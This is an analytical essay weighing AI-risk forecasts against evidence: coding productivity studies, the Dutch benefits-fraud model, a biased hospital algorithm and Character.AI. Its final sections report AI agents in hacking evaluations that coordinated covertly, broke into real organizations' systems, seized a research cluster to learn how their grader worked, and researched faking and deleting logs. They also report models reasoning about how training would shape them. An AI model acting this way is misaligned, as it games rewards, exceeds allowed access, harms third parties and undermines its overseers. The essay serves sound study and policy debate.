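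Evidence from programming supports the view that agents are more useful. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code, raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with agents that work interactively with a programmer and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

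Developers now use models as agents, both alone and in large teams, and the companies that sell them make bold claims about the results. Google said that its agents had built an operating system for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned that claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and called for independent evaluation.

Drexler was therefore too quick to suggest that people would find little extra value in agents. But most coding agents work on assigned tasks that come to an end, which fits his category of task-focused agents. He doubted there would be demand for agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals, and a count of commits doesn't measure that demand.

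Drexler's account of AI research has held up best. AI has taken over that research piece by piece, and companies still train a model, release it and then train a successor. His expectation that translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy would come from largely separate systems has held up less well, because the leading models are now general-purpose.

This weakens two of his safeguards. First, he relied on diverse systems to check one another's work. A team of agents may divide a task much as his services would, but if the agents are all copies of one model, the copy that reviews a design may miss the same flaw as the copy that produced it. Second, he hoped that services would arrive before dangerous agents. When the same model can be a service or an agent, depending on the software around it, defenders may get no head start.

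Drexler expected automated research to bring familiar problems, such as failures, crime and economic disruption, sooner and perhaps in more severe forms than people anticipated. He thought the extreme risks might be easier to avoid than Bostrom feared, but that they too could arrive early.

### Invention, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" means people can and should treat AI as a tool they control, and can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is mundane or predictable.

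"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes several stages between a discovery and its effects. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption begins when people decide to use the products, and the effects spread as organizations change how they work. In slides of the same title, Narayanan cites individuals using AI to make simple apps as an example of early adoption. A later stage would be software that adapts itself to each user to an extreme degree.

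Each stage has its own maximum speed. A laboratory can release a better model overnight, but before a hospital can rely on it, staff must be trained, the model must be tested, and the hospital must decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did.

They also think the word "superintelligence" confuses the issue. In a passage quoted by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into capability and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. For example, a model might work out an excellent investment strategy but have no access to a bank account. Someone would have to grant that access, and could limit or revoke it. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI in this way.

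Bostrom would answer that a sufficiently capable agent could acquire power that nobody meant to give it, by deceiving people or breaking into computers. The distinction between capability and power does not rule this out, but it means that anyone who forecasts catastrophe has to explain how the agent would use its capability to gain power.

### Resilience or prevention

To deal with catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology. In that case, they expect its main harms, such as greater inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies.

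One advantage of resilience is that it does not depend on knowing where a threat will come from. Repairing software quickly helps against a criminal, a hostile state or a misbehaving agent. By contrast, a policy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands can fail as soon as one model leaks. But resilience depends on something being left to recover, so it is a weaker answer to existential risk.

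Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome but give no probabilities, which makes it hard to settle the argument over drastic measures. Suppose an effective measure would do society 1 unit of harm if AI is a normal technology and prevent 100 units of harm if it is not. The measure would be worthwhile if the chance that AI is not normal were above about 1 percent. Someone could therefore accept that the normal outcome is by far the most likely and still favour prevention. An opponent of the measure would need to show that the danger is extremely unlikely, that the measure would not work, or that it would do much more harm than supposed.

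*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. A gradual start is consistent with either forecast. The reply also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the wrong reason: if AI is abnormally dangerous, it is even more important not to slow the development of defences.

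Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in their guide that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, and that no specific forecast is essential to it. An unexpectedly powerful model would therefore not refute the thesis, but rapid change in hospitals, courts and factories soon after such a model appeared would be strong evidence against it.

### The position in November 2026

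The 2025 essay rejected both a fast takeoff and the need to imagine a world beyond the one it described. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to test for it regularly. They also announced STABL, a new research organization that will study the technology and the obstacles to its use.

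Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle. It includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, who want to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI progress. The second treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to fit AI around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this group understands the obstacles well but often does not go beyond describing them.

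Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, even instant discovery would shorten the total only from twelve years to eight. They next want to ask whether trials could be faster too, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They now argue that institutions need serious reform as well as protection, but they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They also still put resilience at the centre of safety policy, with work on the goals of AI systems as only one part.

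In AI research, they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can easily check success and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace a researcher, but weaker evidence against rapid progress, because on Drexler's account AI can speed up research by taking over some tasks while people do the rest. To measure that speedup, researchers would have to compare how quickly human teams progress with and without AI.

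### More code than finished software

Programming is a useful test of whether human bottlenecks limit the benefits of AI, because the tools are good and programmers adopted them early. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that by the end of 2024, AI was helping write about a third of new software functions in the United States. Less experienced programmers used it most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains, so rapid adoption does not guarantee that everyone benefits.

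Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain in writing code carried over to releasing it. They used a matched event study, which compares developers who start using a tool with similar developers who do not. Coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, but MIT Sloan reports that projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases.

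Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. A common formula for this relationship, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

output = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

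where A is AI's contribution and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If both start at 1 and A rises by 180 percent to 2.8, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an infinite amount of AI would raise it by just 26 percent if human effort stayed the same.

That limit holds only while people review code, talk to customers and decide what to build. If AI learned to do these tasks, the elasticity would change. The estimate describes how programmers worked with the tools they had, so we cannot use it to predict how long the bottleneck will last.

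Releases are also an imperfect measure of benefit, since one release might fix a spelling mistake and another might be an entirely new product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. This suggests the extra apps had not yet created much extra demand. But people have limited time, so they could switch to better apps without using apps more overall.

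### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Experienced forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The biggest errors were about what AI could do. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

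Some of Todd's results show that people adopted AI faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Leading forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue does not measure how much customers gained from AI, however.

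Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point, and he reports none so far. His findings are therefore compatible with those of Demirer and colleagues. Todd mostly measures how well models perform and how much people use and pay for them, while Demirer and colleagues measure how much of the extra work becomes finished software. Together, these findings support Kapoor and colleagues' claim that capabilities can advance much faster than their effects on society. They also weaken the argument that the danger is distant because technical progress is slow.

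Bottlenecks also protect society unevenly. A drug company has to wait for clinical trials, and a software company for its reviewers and customers. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not need the hospital to adopt anything, and neither would an agent that escaped its developer's control. Slow adoption could therefore delay many of AI's benefits but do little to delay some of its worst harms, unless hospitals and other likely targets strengthen their defences first.

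## A benefits fraud model, a hospital algorithm and a companion chatbot: harm from less capable systems

Slow adoption may delay AI's largest effects, but systems already in use have harmed people, and those who consider less capable systems the more immediate concern start from that harm. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that such fears distracted from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors wrote that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present", and blamed the people and companies that deploy it. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), the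 computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that her main short-term worry was people giving AI systems too much autonomy without understanding their weaknesses.

Their reasons differ. Ng thinks the danger from superintelligence is too remote to work on, Crawford and Gebru care about who gets hurt and who is responsible, and Mitchell fears machines that are less competent than they look. The case for putting present harm first depends on three claims:

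1. Less capable systems are already harming people.
2. We know what causes the harm.
3. Remedies exist.

The third matters most for setting priorities, because the value of extra effort depends on how much harm it would prevent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and checks most claims later, so a family can receive a bill long after it has spent the money. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political pressure. By 2019 it was public knowledge that officials had wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded thousands of euros back from them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

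*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the risk model the office used. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. It compared each new or changed claim with those examples using a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave the claim a score from 0 to 1. Staff were supposed to review every claim that scored above 0.8, along with the highest-scoring claims below that.

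One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher risk score, although this alone could never get a claim selected. On a scorecard from May 2018, the indicator changed a claim's total by nine points. The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict which claims were wrong.

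Taking nationality out did not remove all the information related to it. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), a junior finance minister, reported that another indicator was linked to nationality. It measured the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's own documents said was meant to show how long someone had been in the country.

A high score from the model delayed payment until an official had reviewed the claim, but it did not determine who would lose their benefits. The official could ask for documents but could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so had no obvious place to start looking for a mistake. Until the end of 2019, staff also applied the law strictly. They could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim past payments if some information was missing or if the parents had not paid a small part of their own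 contribution.

From 2014 to 2019, officials reviewed about 79,000 people the model had selected, counting rent and childcare benefits together. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The office also passed risk scores to a team that helped launch investigations into suspected organized fraud, although the ministry had told parliament a few months earlier that those investigations did not use the model. The state secretary could not rule out that this had put the selected people at greater risk of disproportionate harm.

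These 79,000 people are not the same group as the scandal's victims. Many of their reviews may have ended without a penalty, and officials found some victims in other ways, such as by investigating their childcare agency. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the ministry later recognized more than 40,000. Nobody has shown how many would have escaped harm if the office had chosen claims at random. The harm came from the combination of a biased selection method, reviewers who couldn't see why a claim had been selected, and a rule that punished small mistakes severely.

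### Most flagged families can be honest

Most of the people a fraud model flags can be innocent, even if the model is quite accurate. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. These numbers are invented, since the Dutch model's error rates aren't known.

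| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged claims, about 15 percent, are fraudulent. The model does narrow the search, because a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random. But an official who assumes that a flagged family is guilty will be wrong about five times out of six. For at least half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent, the model could flag no more than about 0.9 percent of honest claims.

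The damage therefore depends on what officials do after the model flags a family. If they ask the 4,950 honest families for a document and accept late replies, most lose some time and have to wait for their money. If a fifth of these families cannot find the document and officials reclaim everything, 990 honest families lose their benefits, more than the number of frauds the model found.

Training can also make a model rate a group as riskier because officials checked it more often. Suppose that two groups each submit 10,000 claims and 3 percent of each group's claims are incorrect, but staff check 20 percent of the first group's claims and 10 percent of the second's. They will find 60 incorrect claims in the first group and 30 in the second. A model trained on those 90 cases without correcting for the extra checks could wrongly rate the first group as riskier. The regulator did not establish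 that this happened in the Netherlands, but it can happen whenever a model learns from cases that officials chose themselves.

### What the regulator found and how long it took

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the benefits office had broken data protection law in three ways. The office kept unnecessary records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities. It used nationality as an indicator in the risk model. It also used nationality in searches for organized fraud, and in one case requested information on every applicant with Ghanaian nationality.

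The regulator judged the second and third practices discriminatory. Foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to receive the benefit, so the office had some reason to consider nationality. But it could have used a single indicator for whether a person met the residence conditions, which would have grouped Dutch citizens with foreigners who were there lawfully. The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination, because it could not establish that officials had meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin or could have foreseen that effect.

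The ministry accepted these conclusions, and the regulator fined the finance minister in 2021. This part of the problem was therefore simple to fix, but the fix came late. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office acknowledged in April 2019 that this statement was wrong or incomplete. According to a ministry letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publication service, managers approved a privacy assessment of the model in March 2021, eight months after the office had permanently stopped using it.

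The second claim in the case for present harm is thus true of this scandal in 2026, but was not true while the harm was happening. Officials had denied the cause, so outsiders could not identify it, and the families could not see their own scores.

### Compensation in 2026

Compensating victims has been much harder than turning off the model. By early 2026 the government had finished nearly all the main assessments of who was a victim, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Many parents were still waiting for payments for further damage. One organization that handles those claims was settling about 300 a month in September, but needed to settle at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports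 that about 1,000 people had signed up with the organization and seen no progress. A faster online route can produce an offer within a month, but four out of five victims choose the slower route, which lets them tell someone their story.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources close to the assessments, that the ministry had also wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, for a total of at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that this delayed help for real victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every case. It does not plan to ask for the money back.

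Money also cannot restore everything, because some affected families had children taken into care. The government had promised to review all of those cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now. On 25 November a court in The Hague ruled that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. A week later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). In October the cabinet had sent parliament a bill that would set out the steps and deadlines for support more clearly (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

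### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The Dutch model used nationality directly, but an algorithm can also treat groups unequally without any data on which group a person belongs to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) showed this in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The software calculated a risk score from a patient's past insurance claims and did not include race.

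The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital, so they could compare how ill patients with the same score were. At a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients.

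The software was designed to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. If two patients both need $10,000 of treatment but one can get only $8,000 of it, software that predicts both costs perfectly will rank that patient lower, even though she is just as ill.

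The problem was therefore the objective, as in Russell's diagnosis. More accurate predictions would not have solved it, and testing the software only against future costs would have missed it. Mitchell's worry about machines that are less competent than they look does not quite fit this case, because the software was competent at the task its designers set.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates the effect on patients by simulating a fairer selection. The simulation replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The bias therefore excluded more than half of the Black patients who would otherwise have qualified.

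The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted. When they combined predicted health with predicted cost, the bias fell by 84 percent, a result also reported in Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. They measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same scores. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, that number fell from 48,772 to 7,758.

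This is the best evidence in the three cases that a remedy can be simple and effective. Once someone had noticed that cost was a poor substitute for need, and had the data to prove it, the developers did not need a new theory of human values or a more powerful model. Even so, chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of health, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The study also measured who would be selected for help, not how many patients became more ill because they were not selected.

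### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many from fiction. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to draw children into intense and sometimes sexual relationships, and that her son's attachment to one of them had contributed to his death. Other families later brought similar cases, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

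In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida claims to continue, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether the law would then provide a remedy, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others, which left the question of cause undecided.

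Chat records contain what a character wrote to a child and how long they talked, but researchers cannot tell from the records alone what would have happened without the conversations, since a child may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in distress. To find out whether such products raise the risk in general, researchers would have to compare users with similar young people who do not use them. Causes are harder to establish here than in the hospital case, where the researchers could compare the score with the patients' medical records.

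A company can act before anyone settles that question. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, and that it would limit these chats to two hours a day until then. It also introduced new age checks. The ban protects children only if the checks can identify them, and it does nothing for vulnerable adults.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, as Futurism noted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A companion service's records can include its users' most private conversations, and TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that the attorneys general had objected to the sale of these records. In early December a buyer won the platform at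 auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needed a court's approval. According to Character.AI's announcement of the sale, the service will continue and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Character.AI is a narrow product built on a general-purpose technology. The company turns a language model into a companion through instructions, further training and an app that encourages people to return. The underlying model's score on a mathematics test is almost useless for predicting how it will respond to a lonely teenager after weeks of conversation.

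A government can restrict companion products without restricting the models they run on, and some laws now do this. But anyone can build another companion on an open-weight model, so closing one service to children does not remove the risk. Better general-purpose models could make future companions safer if developers train the models to recognize distress, but they could also make companions more absorbing if the company deploying them mainly wants people to keep talking.

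### Are these harms limited?

People who put superintelligence first can accept everything in these three cases. They reply that the harm, however terrible for its victims, is limited, and that society can recover from it but not from extinction. The Dutch office stopped using its model, the hospital researchers found a better target, and Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to children.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes this as the usual way of separating social risks, which are limited and recoverable, from existential ones. It cites an interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

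"Recoverable" has to mean recoverable for society here, because a family cannot recover from the death of a child, and a girl who grew up in foster care cannot get those years back. Someone who thinks justice requires a state to repair its past wrongs before spending money on future dangers will not be persuaded by a comparison of scale. But if the aim is to prevent as much loss as possible, the reply is strong. The three cases do not refute it, because together they involve some tens of thousands of families, several deaths, and a large but unmeasured loss of health care.

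### Many small failures

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that limited harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with the "decisive" one, in which the catastrophe comes as one sudden event, as in the paperclip story. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. That shock might have been manageable if it had come earlier.

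The rate at which harms arrive may matter more than the size of each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI systems cause 4 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and that courts, regulators and journalists can repair 5, so no damage builds up. If the systems cause 6 units a year instead, 1 unit is left unrepaired each year, and the total reaches 20 after 20 years. Now suppose that damaged institutions are also worse at repair, so that each unrepaired unit reduces the amount they can repair each year by 0.1. The total then passes 20 in the twelfth year. If the country cannot function with more than 20 units of damage, it collapses even though the systems never caused more than 6 in a single year.

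The Dutch compensation scheme has a similar problem on a small scale. It was settling 300 claims a month when it needed to settle 675, so it was falling further behind its target, and the effort spent on people who were not victims delayed help for those who were. But the Dutch case is also evidence of resilience. An ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament, a regulator and the courts exposed the scandal, and a government fell without any wider breakdown.

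Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each problem makes the others worse, and the world may never recover.

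She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that a crisis can spread around the world, but it gives much less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered. Permanence is the least developed step in her argument, and without it the scenario would be an enormous disaster rather than an existential one.

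Another objection is that nobody can track or predict how so many small effects will interact. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor for early signs of instability. She wants researchers to simulate the process on computers. Until they do, it is difficult to assess her claim that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one. Her scenario also includes powerful systems that attack power grids and help people make biological weapons, so it shows more about the combined danger from many kinds of AI than about the danger from benefits software.

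If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harm is also work on existential risk, and the two sides have less reason to compete for money. She proposes separate bodies to watch for damage in each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI development.

Her argument would not put every present harm first, however, since she notes that not all social risks have existential implications. On her account, software that weakens trust in courts or elections would matter more than a hospital algorithm that deprives sick people of care, even if the algorithm hurts more people. Crawford and Gebru, by contrast, want attention for people whom AI systems are hurting now, whether or not their suffering makes a collapse more likely.

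## What general-purpose agents did in 2026 and which forecast it supports

Bostrom and Russell based their arguments mainly on machines that did not exist yet, but we can now compare the forecasts with real events. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their general-purpose models, working as agents, had broken into other organizations' computers, although nobody had told them to attack those organizations.

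Both companies were testing how well their models could hack. In these tests, an agent has to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The companies had left off many of the safeguards they put on public versions, because they wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, back to May. That month, agents in training found a way to leave one another notes in a shared piece of internal software and to reach the internet through it, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone and offline. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know that the agents were communicating. The repairs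 happened to erase the notes, testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

Many of these agents were stuck. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, outside investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

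The attackers ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for other systems. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Others broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company. By 19 July, agents had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data. Hugging Face closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected systems. It was still investigating the effect on customers and partners when UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* appeared. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki.

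OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

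### Anthropic's agents and three other organizations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of those runs. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests had left the internet connected, so Claude could reach those systems without escaping the test environment.

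The six runs involved three models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, the most serious harm Anthropic found. In all four of its runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. Early on, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
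- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the partners that build its tests, and it plans more training to keep models from going to the lengths Mythos 5 did. It also began arranging an independent review with METR.

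### What the agents were after

OpenAI's incident fits Russell's diagnosis best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 1 for passing a task and 0 for anything else. If the task is impossible, an honest agent gets 0, while a scheme with a 2 percent chance of fooling the scorer gets 0.02 on average. The scheme scores higher however much trouble it causes strangers, because the score doesn't count that trouble. If an honest report that the task was broken earned 0.1, the scheme would need a better than 10 percent chance of fooling the scorer to do better. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely.

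Most of what the agents did was unnecessary, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. They then read the published paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems were also seeking the software that graded them.

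The incident also gives some support to Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to what they called the "collective", which is close to the resource gathering Bostrom predicted. But his thesis is about agents with very different final goals, whereas these agents were all taking the same test, and most of them ran on the same model. They also showed little interest in their own survival, which Bostrom had allowed for in software that can copy itself. Some deliberately ended their runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted.

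A stable final goal is harder to find in the records. Agents that read the same message board made opposite choices, and one that refused to take part called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face. A third agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorization and continued. In the off-switch game, deferring is safe because the person with the switch knows and cares about the result, but this agent deferred to another agent that had no authority to approve anything.

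The investigators did find that the agents had extensively researched how to fake and delete records of their actions. They were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, though the behaviour resembles that of a machine hiding from its overseers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. False records would still mislead people who relied on them.

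Anthropic's incidents began with the models' false belief about where they were. The models held it for most of each run while doing the assigned task. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing "a goal of its own" and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That description fits the research model, which stopped, but is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real and carried on. In two of the runs, Opus 4.7 did so by reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. The task was badly specified because the instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag, but a person with the same instructions would probably have stopped to ask.

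### Reasoning about future training

More direct evidence about goals comes from models that write about their own training. Højmark and Newman (2026) read test transcripts at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and describe their findings in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests did not mention training.

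A machine would need this kind of reasoning to protect its final goals from change, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, or to fake good behaviour during training and pursue something else afterwards. But GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking, as the model learned to reason at length about how graders would score it. OpenAI has found such reasoning difficult to interpret in its own models. A model may recognize a safety test and still guess wrongly which answer the test rewards.

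OpenAI found similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. In other cases it asked OpenAI to exclude its output from training or give it a negative reward.

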